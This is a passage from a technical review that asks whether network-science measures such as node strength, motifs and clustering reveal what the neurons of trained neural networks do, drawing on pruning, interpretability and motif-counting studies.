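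The arrangement of the starting weights therefore has a real but small effect on training. A likely reason is that neurons with a large in-strength respond strongly to nearly every input, an effect that Kutsuna's method removed. But this may not be the whole explanation, because ResNet-18 also improved, and its batch normalisation already removes each neuron's average response. Rewiring brings both in-strengths and out-strengths close to zero, and the change in out-strengths affects how gradients flow back through the network. Scabini and colleagues always changed both together, so we cannot tell from their results which of the two matters.

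## Does a neuron's strength say what the neuron does?

Because accuracy is measured for a whole network and node strength for a single neuron, a more direct test is whether a neuron's function can be inferred from its strength. Testolin and colleagues looked for such a link in 2018 by comparing the degrees and strengths of neurons with different functions.

### Strength and receptive fields

Their main model was a deep belief network that learned to generate images like the MNIST digits. A deep belief network is a stack of two-layer networks trained one after another, each learning to reproduce the activity of the layer below. This one had layers of 784, 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, with about 1.6 million connections. A second model had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and learned from 80,000 patches of natural scenes, each 40 by 40 pixels.

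To describe a neuron's function, the team drew its receptive field, a picture of the image features that tend to activate it. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, this is simply its incoming weights arranged as an image, with the lowest weight in black and the highest in white. For neuron $l$ in the second hidden layer, the value at pixel $i$ is

$$r_{il} = \sum_j w^{(1)}_{ij}\, w^{(2)}_{jl},$$

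the sum over all two-step paths from the pixel to the neuron, which ignores the activation function. First-layer neurons had receptive fields with small blobs and strokes, and deeper neurons had more complex ones, including edges and digit shapes.

An algorithm then sorted the neurons of each layer into at most 20 groups with similar-looking receptive fields. Testolin and colleagues dropped groups of fewer than ten neurons, deleted weights below the cutoff of 0.1, and compared the average degree and strength of the remaining groups.

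Training on digits shifted the weights towards negative values, mainly in the first and third layers. Training on natural images kept the average weight around zero but made the distribution lopsided, with long tails. The team suspected that the black background of the digits caused the difference. Many neurons in the digit network responded to one small spot or stroke and had negative weights to the rest of the image. The typical strength in a layer may therefore depend on the contrast in the training images as well as on the task.

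Across groups, average degree and average strength had a correlation of 0.56 in the first hidden layer of the digit network, −0.71 in the second, and 0.87 in the natural-image network. If degree counts strong edges of both signs, groups with more strong edges also had higher summed weights where the correlation was positive, while the extra strong edges in the digit network's second layer were mostly negative. The relationship was therefore inconsistent, even between neighbouring layers of one network. The estimates are also imprecise because each layer had only about 17 groups, judging from the reported p-values. For the correlation of 0.56, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.11 to 0.82.

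These correlations also relate one measure of the wiring to another, and they involve function only through the grouping. A direct test would check whether neurons in the same group have more similar strengths than neurons in different groups. The grouping method makes a link between group and strength hard to find, because it compares pictures scaled from each neuron's lowest weight to its highest. Adding 0.01 to all 784 incoming weights of a neuron would leave its picture unchanged but raise its in-strength by 7.84.

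### Dead units

Strength did reveal one unusual group of neurons. Many neurons in the third hidden layer had nearly the same strength, which produced a high peak in the distribution, and all the neurons in that peak had exactly the same receptive field. Testolin and colleagues identified them as dead units, neurons that have failed to learn a feature of their own, and suggested that the layer had more neurons than necessary.

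The paper places this peak at about 10 in its results but between −8 and −10 in its discussion. The negative value fits better with the mostly negative strengths elsewhere in the network. If half of the 500 neurons in the layer below are active and the weights are evenly spread, a neuron with an in-strength of −10 receives a total input of −5. With a sigmoid and no bias, it would be on 0.7% of the time. A neuron with an in-strength of 10 would be on 99.3% of the time, which would make it equally uninformative.

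The learning rule suggests how so many neurons could become identical. It changes the weight between two neurons in proportion to the difference between how often they are active together when the network is given real data and when it generates its own. At the start, all neurons in a hidden layer are about equally likely to be on, so their weights change in nearly the same way. If these changes switch a neuron off almost completely, it is hardly ever active in either condition, so its weights nearly stop changing and keep the pattern it shares with the others.

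Testolin and colleagues needed both measures to find the dead units, using strength to locate the peak and receptive fields to explain it. For the network as a whole, they concluded that their analysis of the groups "hardly gives clear explanations on how the neural network works". They also tried other centrality measures, which added nothing relevant.

### Why strong neurons can be unimportant

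The dead units were obvious candidates for removal, but their strengths were far from zero. This casts some doubt on the idea in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics* that unusually strong neurons may carry task information and weak ones can be pruned. The 2021 paper suggests using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to decide how unusual a neuron's strength is before removing it. But even a very unusual strength may have little to do with what the neuron contributes.

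One reason is that positive and negative weights cancel. In the residual networks that Brock and colleagues trained, nearly every convolutional neuron has an in-strength of zero, so almost all of them would be candidates for pruning if judged by in-strength.

In-strength also leaves out the neuron's bias. A ReLU neuron with three incoming weights of 1, inputs between 0 and 1, and a bias of −4 has an in-strength of 3, but its pre-activation never rises above −1, so it always outputs zero.

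What a neuron does depends on its inputs as much as on its weights. If a corner pixel is black in every image, a neuron can have a weight of 10 on that pixel without ever responding to it. A strong signal may also carry no information. If a neuron's activation is 5 for every image, one could remove the neuron and add 5 times each of its outgoing weights to the corresponding bias in the next layer without changing the network's output.

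### Tests of pruning by strength

These examples show that the rule can fail, but it might still work for most neurons in trained networks. The most favourable result comes from *Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), which takes its definition of node strength from Barrat and colleagues. Its method, Importance Pruning, which removes the weakest neurons during training, cut the number of parameters by up to 80% with almost no loss of accuracy. However, these networks were sparse from the start, so a neuron could have low strength simply because it had few connections, which cannot happen in a dense layer.

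In *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026) compared eleven pruning methods on dense networks. They trained 30 ReLU networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, to separate two interlocking spirals of points. For each method, they measured the largest percentage of the 200 hidden neurons it could remove while keeping validation accuracy above 90%. The table gives this percentage for five of the methods.

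| What the method uses | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute incoming weights | 43.5 | 20.7 |
| Root of the sum of squared incoming weights | 72.2 | 20.7 |
| Size of the neuron's pre-activations on the training data | 70.2 | 31.3 |
| Weight size, adjusted for each layer (SP-LAMP) | 90.5 | 66.7 |
| Penalty on whole neurons during further training (DropNeuron) | 95.6 | 93.3 |

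Absolute in-strength, the sum of absolute incoming weights, came last of the eleven methods. The two values of 20.7 are averages over only some of the networks, because in the others the method had no usable result without retraining.

Differences in the number of incoming weights may explain part of this failure. A neuron in the first hidden layer has two incoming weights, one for each coordinate of a point, and a neuron in the second has 100. If a single ranking covers both layers, the first-layer neurons will usually have the lowest sums and be removed first. The network would then break down when the first layer was nearly empty. At that point just under half of all neurons would be gone, which is close to the 43.5% in the table. The much better result of the layer-adjusted score also supports this explanation. Absolute strength may therefore be a better guide within one layer than its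 last place suggests.

*Neural Pruning for 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2025) ranks the neurons of a scene-rendering network by their weights, and reports slightly better image quality when the ranking uses outgoing weights instead of incoming ones. A neuron's total strength, which combines the two, can hide this difference because incoming weights dominate the total when the neuron has far more inputs than outputs.

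A ranking can also be compared with the damage caused by removing each neuron. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) reports such a test on ResNet-32, a residual image classifier, switching off one neuron at a time and recording the change in the loss. A score based on the size of the weights had a rank correlation with the measured importance of 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This correlation means that roughly 65% of pairs of neurons are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A score that used gradients did about equally well. The size of the weights therefore gives some information about importance, although according to the paper the correlation can be much lower when the scores are normalised differently.

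### Pruning a language model by its weights

In language models, weight-based scores can fail badly. These models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which pass information between words, with feedforward (MLP) layers. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) studies Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each of its MLP neurons has two sets of incoming weights, which produce two values. One value passes through an activation function and is then multiplied by the other. Martra scored the neurons in four ways and each time removed the 10% with the lowest scores.

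The table shows the effect on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Score used to remove 10% of neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 5.4 |
| Range from lowest to highest weight, added over both sets | 17.9 |
| Variance of the weights, added over both sets | 407 |
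| Root of the sum of squared weights, added over both sets | 551 |
| Sum of absolute weights, multiplied over both sets | 1,523 |

Removing the neurons with the lowest scores did the most damage when the score was the one closest to node strength, so some of those neurons were very important to the model. Martra did not test random removal. If it did less damage, low strength would be a sign of importance in this model.

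The range may have worked better because it protects neurons with one or two very large weights among many small ones. The weights of such a neuron can have a low total, but the few large ones could matter a great deal. Disparity is designed to measure this unevenness, which strength leaves out.

Work on single weights supports this explanation. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights (the "neurons" of the title) by size and by how much accuracy changed when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They warn that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the overlap figure is most reliable for small networks.

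Chen and colleagues also removed bands of weights and retrained the networks. In two residual networks, removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights did lasting damage, but the networks recovered almost fully after losing other bands of large weights. A neuron with 784 incoming edges has on average fewer than one edge in the top 0.1%, and its strength adds any such edge to hundreds of others.

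Martra and Kulick et al. both summed the weights after discarding their signs. Neither tested the signed strength that *Characterizing Learning Dynamics* proposes. Signed strength could be a better measure of a neuron's importance only if importance is related to the balance of positive and negative weights.

Newer methods for language models take the inputs into account. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) explains in a review that a few activations in these models are far larger than the rest, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its contribution. A method called Wanda instead scores the weight $w_{ij}$ from input $j$ to neuron $i$ as

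$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert x_j \rVert$ is the overall size of input $j$ across a small sample of text. A weight of 0.05 on an input of size 100 scores 5, while a weight of 2 on an input of size 0.1 scores only 0.2. Wanda significantly outperforms pruning by weight size alone, according to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026).

Wanda removes single weights, not neurons, but its scores are related to strength. If all inputs had the same size, the scores of a neuron's incoming edges would add up to its absolute in-strength times a constant. The sum differs from this only because inputs vary in size, which a graph of the weights does not record.

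### Is a single neuron a meaningful unit?

Ranking neurons by importance makes most sense if each neuron has its own function. For several years, many interpretability researchers doubted that neurons work this way. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The best-known counterexample was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

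The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. A neuron's strength would then add up weights that serve unrelated purposes. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to split a model's activations into a larger number of more interpretable features.

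In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped find the original examples, says the cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were interpretable, but 99–100% were in the new version.

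For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In audits of Qwen3-32B that Cammarata calls preliminary, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on the minimum activation strength counted and on what qualifies as one job.

The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internal processes.

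More systematic evidence supports part of Cammarata's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. On a grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested a 35-billion-parameter language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, though some combined unrelated functions. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text.

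Interpretable neurons do not make a model easy to explain if it uses very many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

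*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted the word "John" both when the answer was John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it was the John credited with writing the fourth Gospel. Judged by what activates it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. The 1% finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim because it concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion, not whether all its activations have one cause.

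If neurons are meaningful units after all, there is more reason to measure them individually, but strength still leaves out the information these studies use to identify what a neuron does. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In-strength at best predicts a neuron's average response, and neurons with the same average can react strongly to completely different words.

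Out-strength has a similar limitation. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an MLP neuron multiplies a fixed list of outgoing weights by its activation and adds the result to the model's internal state. Its contribution depends on which weights are large, but out-strength is only the sum of all the weights. The lists (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) add up to 4, but they change entirely different parts of the state.

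## Do motifs and communities reveal more than single neurons?

A neuron's strength is the sum of its weights, which doesn't show which neurons it connects to. Patterns that involve several neurons keep some of this information. Network scientists look for motifs, which are small wiring patterns of a few vertices, and communities, which are larger groups of densely linked vertices. Finding either requires more decisions from the researcher than summing weights does, and some of those decisions can produce patterns that training did not create.

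### Counting motifs

A motif is a wiring pattern that occurs more often in a network than in random versions of it. In a dense neural network, a researcher first deletes the weak edges by thresholding. A program then goes through all connected groups of, say, four neurons and counts each pattern. It repeats the count in many randomised versions of the graph and gives each pattern a Z-score,

$$Z = \frac{N_{\mathrm{real}} - \langle N_{\mathrm{random}}\rangle}{\sigma_{\mathrm{random}}},$$

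where $\langle N_{\mathrm{random}}\rangle$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in the random graphs. These graphs are the null model. *Characterization of complex networks*, a survey of network measures, describes the usual choice, in which every vertex keeps the degree it has in the real network.

In a small example, we can count every random graph. Suppose that four neurons each send to two of the four neurons in the next layer, and that each of those receives from two. There are 90 ways to draw these edges. In 18 of them, the graph splits into two separate halves, each containing two neurons that both send to the same two others, a four-neuron pattern called a bi-fan. The other 72 graphs each form a single ring through all eight neurons and contain no bi-fans. The random graphs therefore have 0.4 bi-fans on average, with a standard deviation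 of 0.8, so a network with two bi-fans has a Z-score of (2 − 0.4)/0.8 = 2.

In a normal distribution, only about 2% of values lie that far above the mean, but 20% of these random graphs have two bi-fans. Z-scores are easy to interpret only if the random counts are roughly normal, and *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* (2023) mentions checking this first. Z-scores also tend to be higher in larger networks, so *Analysis of Triplet Motifs in Biological Signed Oriented Graphs* (2018) divides each one by the square root of the sum of all squared Z-scores in the same network before comparing networks.

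### Motifs in a small classifier

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, counted motifs in a network with 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, and 4 outputs. They trained it to sort artificial data into four classes. In one dataset, the 31 features formed a binary tree, like a series of questions about living things (does it move, and if so, does it swim?). In the other, the features belonged to four separate groups, and each example activated only one group. They set the starting weights using small normally distributed numbers, orthogonal matrices, or Xavier initialisation, which scales the weights to the width of the layers. The tasks were easy, and training accuracy reached 100% within a few passes through the data.

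Two four-neuron patterns stood out for every combination of dataset and starting weights. One was the diamond, in which a neuron sends to two others that both send to a fourth. Zambra and colleagues call the other "bi-parallel", but elsewhere that name usually means the diamond, so they probably mean the bi-fan. They noted that both patterns are also common in the networks of proteins that pass signals through living cells, and suggested that the two kinds of network might process information in similar ways.

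Zambra and colleagues' results for six-neuron patterns were harder to interpret. Variants of one pattern, which looks like a small layered network, appeared in all conditions, often with an edge or two missing. Other patterns differed between datasets and between starting weights, and they could not tell whether these differences came from the data or from noise in training. The common six-neuron patterns also had no clear relationship to the four-neuron ones.

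Zambra and colleagues also observed that networks with orthogonal or Xavier weights learned faster and had more pronounced diamonds and bi-fans before training, which might mean that these patterns help learning. But both schemes also produced larger starting weights, which can speed up learning on their own. Another complication is that, for each scheme, they derived a single cutoff for deleting edges from the untrained and trained weights together, so a network with very small starting weights lost most of its edges and therefore most of its patterns.

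### What layering alone produces

Zambra and colleagues warn that the layered design may itself favour the patterns they found. Counting the possible edges supports this. Edges run only between adjacent layers, so four neurons can have at most four edges among them, and only the diamond and the bi-fan have four.

Their cutoff lets us estimate the size of the effect. They fitted a normal curve to the weights and deleted every weight where the curve was at least 55% of its peak height. If the weights are normally distributed, this removes everything within 1.09 standard deviations of the mean, or about 73% of the edges. They chose 55% as a compromise between keeping small weights and saving computing time, and describe such settings as heuristic.

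If the remaining 27% of the edges are scattered at random, the network contains about 350 diamonds and 550 bi-fans on average. If the null model keeps each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges but lets edges run between any two layers, its random graphs contain only about 75 diamonds and 240 bi-fans. Both patterns would then get high Z-scores even though the network has learned nothing.

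Zambra and colleagues say only that their random graphs follow the local properties of the original, so it is unclear whether these graphs had layers. But their results fit the explanation, because diamonds and bi-fans were already the most significant patterns before training, when the weights were still random.

A null model that keeps the layers would separate the effect of training from that of the layered architecture. It would be built by repeatedly picking two edges that join the same two layers, $a \to b$ and $c \to d$, and replacing them with $a \to d$ and $c \to b$. These swaps scramble the wiring but preserve the layers and every neuron's degrees. An untrained network with independent weights should then have Z-scores close to zero, so high scores that appear only after training would be a result of training. The scores would also have to stay high over a range of cutoffs.

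### Adding signs

Networks can contain the same motifs but compute different functions when the motifs ignore the signs of the weights. The network that calculates $|x_1 - x_2|$ contains two diamonds and one bi-fan. Making its two negative weights positive leaves all three patterns in place, but the network then calculates $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$.

Signed motifs distinguish edges with positive weights from edges with negative weights. According to *Motif Dynamics in Signed Directional Complex Networks* (2020), this turns 5 directed three-vertex patterns into 22, 10 with two edges and 12 with three. A layered feedforward network can contain only the 10 with two edges, because the other 12 are triangles and its edges run only between adjacent layers. Neurons in a recurrent layer connect to each other, so all 22 can occur once pruning has made the layer sparse.

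In a triangle where neuron A sends to B and C, and B also sends to C, A affects C both directly and through B. Network scientists call the triangle balanced if the product of its three edge signs is positive, which means the two routes push C in the same direction. If equal numbers of positive and negative edges are placed at random, about half of all triangles are balanced, so only a share well above or below half would indicate structure.

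The meaning of such a surplus depends on how the null model treats the signs. *Analysis of Triplet Motifs in Biological Signed Oriented Graphs* preserves each vertex's degrees and the overall ratio of positive to negative edges. If some neurons have mostly positive weights and others mostly negative ones, that alone will make certain signed patterns exceed this baseline, and counting each neuron's positive and negative edges would already show the imbalance. *Motif Dynamics in Signed Directional Complex Networks* uses a stricter null model that also preserves the signs and directions of the edges at each vertex. A surplus over this baseline provides information that the signed degrees of single neurons do not. *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* also includes null models that isolate the effect of the signs by keeping every edge in place and randomising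 only its sign.

Distinguishing edges by sign and weight also increases the number of patterns to test. Zambra and colleagues sorted the surviving edges into strongly positive, strongly negative and mild. With three categories, the diamond has 45 variants and the bi-fan has 27. Among these 72 patterns, about three would have a Z-score above 2 or below −2 by chance, even if the random counts were normally distributed.

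### How to score a division into communities

Community detection looks for groups of vertices with strong edges inside the group and weak edges to the rest. Two scores are common. Modularity compares the weight inside each group with the weight expected from the strengths of its members:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(c)}{2W}\right)^2\right],$$

where $W$ is the total weight of all edges, $W_c$ is the weight of the edges inside group $c$, and $\mathrm{vol}(c)$ is the sum of the strengths of its members. The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each group's weight that leads out of it:

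$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_c \frac{\mathrm{cut}(c)}{\mathrm{vol}(c)},$$

where $\mathrm{cut}(c)$ is the weight of the edges from group $c$ to the rest of the graph. A strong division has a high modularity and a low n-cut. In the example with eight neurons, the graph that splits into separate halves has a modularity of 0.5 and an n-cut of 0. Cutting the ring into two equal arcs gives a modularity of 0.25 and an n-cut of 0.5.

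In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues applied the n-cut to image classifiers. Their graph uses the absolute values of the weights, so the strengths in the formula are absolute strengths. They found the groups, which they call clusters, with spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to position neurons so that strongly connected ones lie close together, then groups neighbouring neurons with k-means.

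Filan and colleagues usually looked for 12 clusters. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of edge weight that leaves a cluster. If the clusters had nothing to do with the weights, this would be about 11/12, or 92%. In untrained dense networks the share was 85–87%, because the algorithm uses chance differences between weights.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the weights matters by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network and clustering the shuffled network, repeating this 50 times per network. The table gives the average share of weight leaving a cluster in dense networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. L1 and L2 are penalties on the absolute and squared weights. In the last four rows, pruning removed 90% of the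 weights.

| Training | Trained network | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 75.5% | 54.2% | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 80.3% | 78.2% | 1 of 5 |
| Standard, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| L1, pruned | 83.9% | 22.7% | 0 of 5 |
| L2, pruned | 69.5% | 71.7% | 3 of 5 |

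Without a weight penalty, trained networks were reliably easier to divide than their shuffled copies, but the differences were small in absolute terms. Even in pruned networks trained with dropout, which were about 23 standard deviations below their shuffled copies, more than two thirds of a cluster's weight led out of it.

With an L1 penalty, the trained networks were much harder to divide than their shuffled copies. This is probably because shuffling a layer of mostly tiny weights leaves some small groups of neurons almost disconnected, which lowers the n-cut without producing a meaningful division. Filan and colleagues found the same problem in some networks trained with an L2 penalty, and retrained those until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

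Results for convolutional networks were mixed. Small networks trained on MNIST had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies only with an L2 penalty and no pruning. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but only by about 1% to 7%.

The result also depends on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, the pruned dense networks still beat their shuffled copies in nearly all cases, but with two clusters, none of the 40 networks did.

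### Clusters without subtasks

Clusters would help to explain a network if they corresponded to parts of its task. Filan and colleagues tested this with datasets that should encourage a division of labour. In one, each image showed two digits side by side and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so separate neurons could process each half. In a control version, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the answer. After pruning, networks trained on sums had an n-cut 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the control. With pictures of clothing, the two differences were closer, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the networks trained on sums had the higher n-cut. We also cannot tell from the n-cut alone whether the clusters correspond to the two halves of the image.

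Another prediction failed. If clusters specialised in different types of input, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should be easier to divide than a network trained on either one alone. Filan and colleagues tested this by mixing MNIST with images of vertical lines. The n-cut for networks trained on the mixtures lay between the values for lines alone (7.4) and digits alone (8.9).

Their most revealing experiment used images of pure noise with random labels. Networks given 60,000 such images could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies, even when the first phase of training lasted 1,000 passes through the data. With only 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were easier to divide than their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 8.75, close to the 8.88 of networks that had learned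 to read digits. This suggests that gradient descent doesn't produce clusters by itself, but that memorising noise is enough to produce them. Because random labels contain no subtasks, a low n-cut does not show that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

Rescaling symmetry is another obstacle. In the five-neuron network from the first section, the two-way division with the lowest n-cut puts $x_1$ and $h_1$ in one group and $x_2$, $h_2$ and $y$ in the other. Dividing the incoming weights of $h_1$ by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 does not change the output, but the best division then puts $h_1$ with $y$, and $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $h_2$. Training tends to keep a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in balance, which limits the problem in practice. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they rescaled every hidden neuron to a standard size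 so that the result would be meaningful.

Wiring can also change a great deal without affecting performance. In pruned MNIST networks, making the starting weights stronger within ten randomly chosen groups of neurons than between them reduced the share of weight leaving a cluster from 74% to 48%, while test accuracy stayed at about 98%.

### What happens when a cluster is removed

A more direct way to look for a cluster's function is to disable the cluster and measure how much worse the network performs. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, did this for a dense network trained on pictures of clothing. It removed the part of a cluster within a single layer and compared the effect with that of removing each of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size from that layer. A few of these parts clearly mattered, but many were too small or had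 little effect.

The paper also removed pairs of units in different layers. If removing one unit did no further damage once the other was gone, the paper inferred that information flows from one to the other. But the second removal may do no further damage simply because a badly damaged network has less accuracy left to lose. The paper states that it provides "almost no understanding of the specific function" of the clusters.

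Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the tests to larger networks in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, comparing each unit with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured how much accuracy fell when they removed a unit, and how much this drop varied between classes, since removing a unit devoted to certain classes should reduce accuracy more on those classes than on others. They also generated an image that excited all the neurons of a unit as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite them all, the neurons probably respond to related features.

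The table shows the results for clusters based on weights. The first column of numbers, the Fisher statistic, is higher when unusually many units do more damage than almost all random groups. Its value by chance is 0.98. The other columns compare the average unit with random groups, where 1 means no difference. A value of 1.2 corresponds to about 1.5 times the effect of a random group, and 0.68 to about half.

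| Network and dataset | Fisher statistic for accuracy loss | Average accuracy loss | Variation between classes | Response to best image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

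Clustering therefore found some unusually important groups, but in three of the five networks the average group mattered less than a random one. The groups were also less specific to particular classes than random groups. Across all their tests, Hod and colleagues found that the clustered groups responded to shared features of the input more reliably than random groups did. But neurons in the same cluster often have strong connections to the same neurons in the layer below, so one image can excite them together even if they do not perform a common subtask. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it cannot identify what a group does.

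These comparisons also don't show whether a group reveals more than its individual neurons do. The random groups match a cluster in size and layer but not in strength, so a cluster may be important only because it contains several individually important neurons. But a group can also have an effect that its neurons don't have individually. For example, two identical neurons might each add 1 to a score, with the network answering "yes" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. Such effects could be detected by comparing the damage from removing a whole cluster with the damage from removing its neurons one at a time. Repeating the test on random groups matched for the importance of their individual neurons would show whether these effects are more common in clusters than expected by chance.

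### A test on networks with known logic

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right answer to check a graph against. Bleher avoided this problem by designing two small networks by hand, both of which decide which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. In the simpler one, four neurons detect $x > 0$, $x < 0$, $y > 0$ and $y < 0$, and four neurons in the next layer each combine two of these detectors to recognise a quadrant.

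In this network, the neuron for the upper right quadrant receives weights of 1 from the detectors for $x > 0$ and $y > 0$, and weights of −1.25 from the other two. The other quadrant neurons follow the same pattern, so all four have an in-strength of −0.5. A count of signed motifs would show that each has two positive and two negative incoming weights, but each neuron's positive and negative degree would show this too. Because −1.25 is larger in absolute value than 1, the strongest edges in a graph of absolute weights connect quadrant neurons to the detectors that inhibit them.

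Bleher's edges, described in the first section, are based on neuron activity. The method shifts the inputs until a neuron or group of neurons is inactive, then links it to any other neuron that responds significantly across 128 inputs. It shifts the inputs because setting the activation to zero directly could put the network into a state that no input can produce. Groups of linked neurons form a directed simplicial complex, which generalises a graph by allowing a connection to join more than two vertices. A group can enter the complex only if all its smaller subgroups are already in it.

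For points in the upper right quadrant, the complex contained ten edges, and the earliest edges linked the quadrant neuron with its two supporting detectors. Only four of the ten correspond to connections in the network. Of the rest, two join neurons in the same layer and four run from a later layer to an earlier one, because a quadrant neuron's activation cannot weaken unless the inputs change in a way that also affects its detectors.

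The complex did not show that the quadrant neuron depends on two detectors jointly, which is the most important fact about it. Moving a point to the left silences the detector for $x > 0$ but doesn't affect the detector for $y > 0$, so there is no edge between them. The method therefore never tested the two together, and their combination appears only as two separate edges. In the second handmade network, six neurons respond to mixtures of $x$ and $y$, but the neuron in the most groups was a different one, which recognises the lower right quadrant. Membership in many groups therefore did not identify the mixed neurons.

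For edges that correspond to real connections, Bleher's results mostly agreed with those of established methods for tracing a network's computation. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the other method kept all of these edges. The larger groups have not been confirmed in this way. The test shows whether silencing several neurons together has an effect, but not whether this effect differs from what the neurons do separately, so a large group is not evidence that its members interact.

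The complexes of trained networks were also less stable. In the handmade networks, different corrections for the large number of statistical tests all gave the same groups. In the trained networks, five of the eight complexes depended on the correction. One had 18 edges and 62 larger groups with the strictest correction, and 24 edges and 196 larger groups with no correction. Six borderline edges accounted for the difference, because each edge that passes the test makes further groups eligible.

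## How much of a network's computation do its node strengths determine?

The experiments described so far found only loose links between a neuron's strength and what the neuron does. Part of the reason is mathematical and holds for any network. Two networks can compute the same function even if their node strengths differ. They can also have the same node strengths but compute different functions, which is the bigger problem. Both facts have short proofs.

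### One function, many strengths

Multiplying a number by a positive factor $c$ does not change its sign, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w_i$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v_j$. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $c$, and divide the outgoing weights by $c$. Along its edge to neuron $j$ of the next layer, the neuron now contributes

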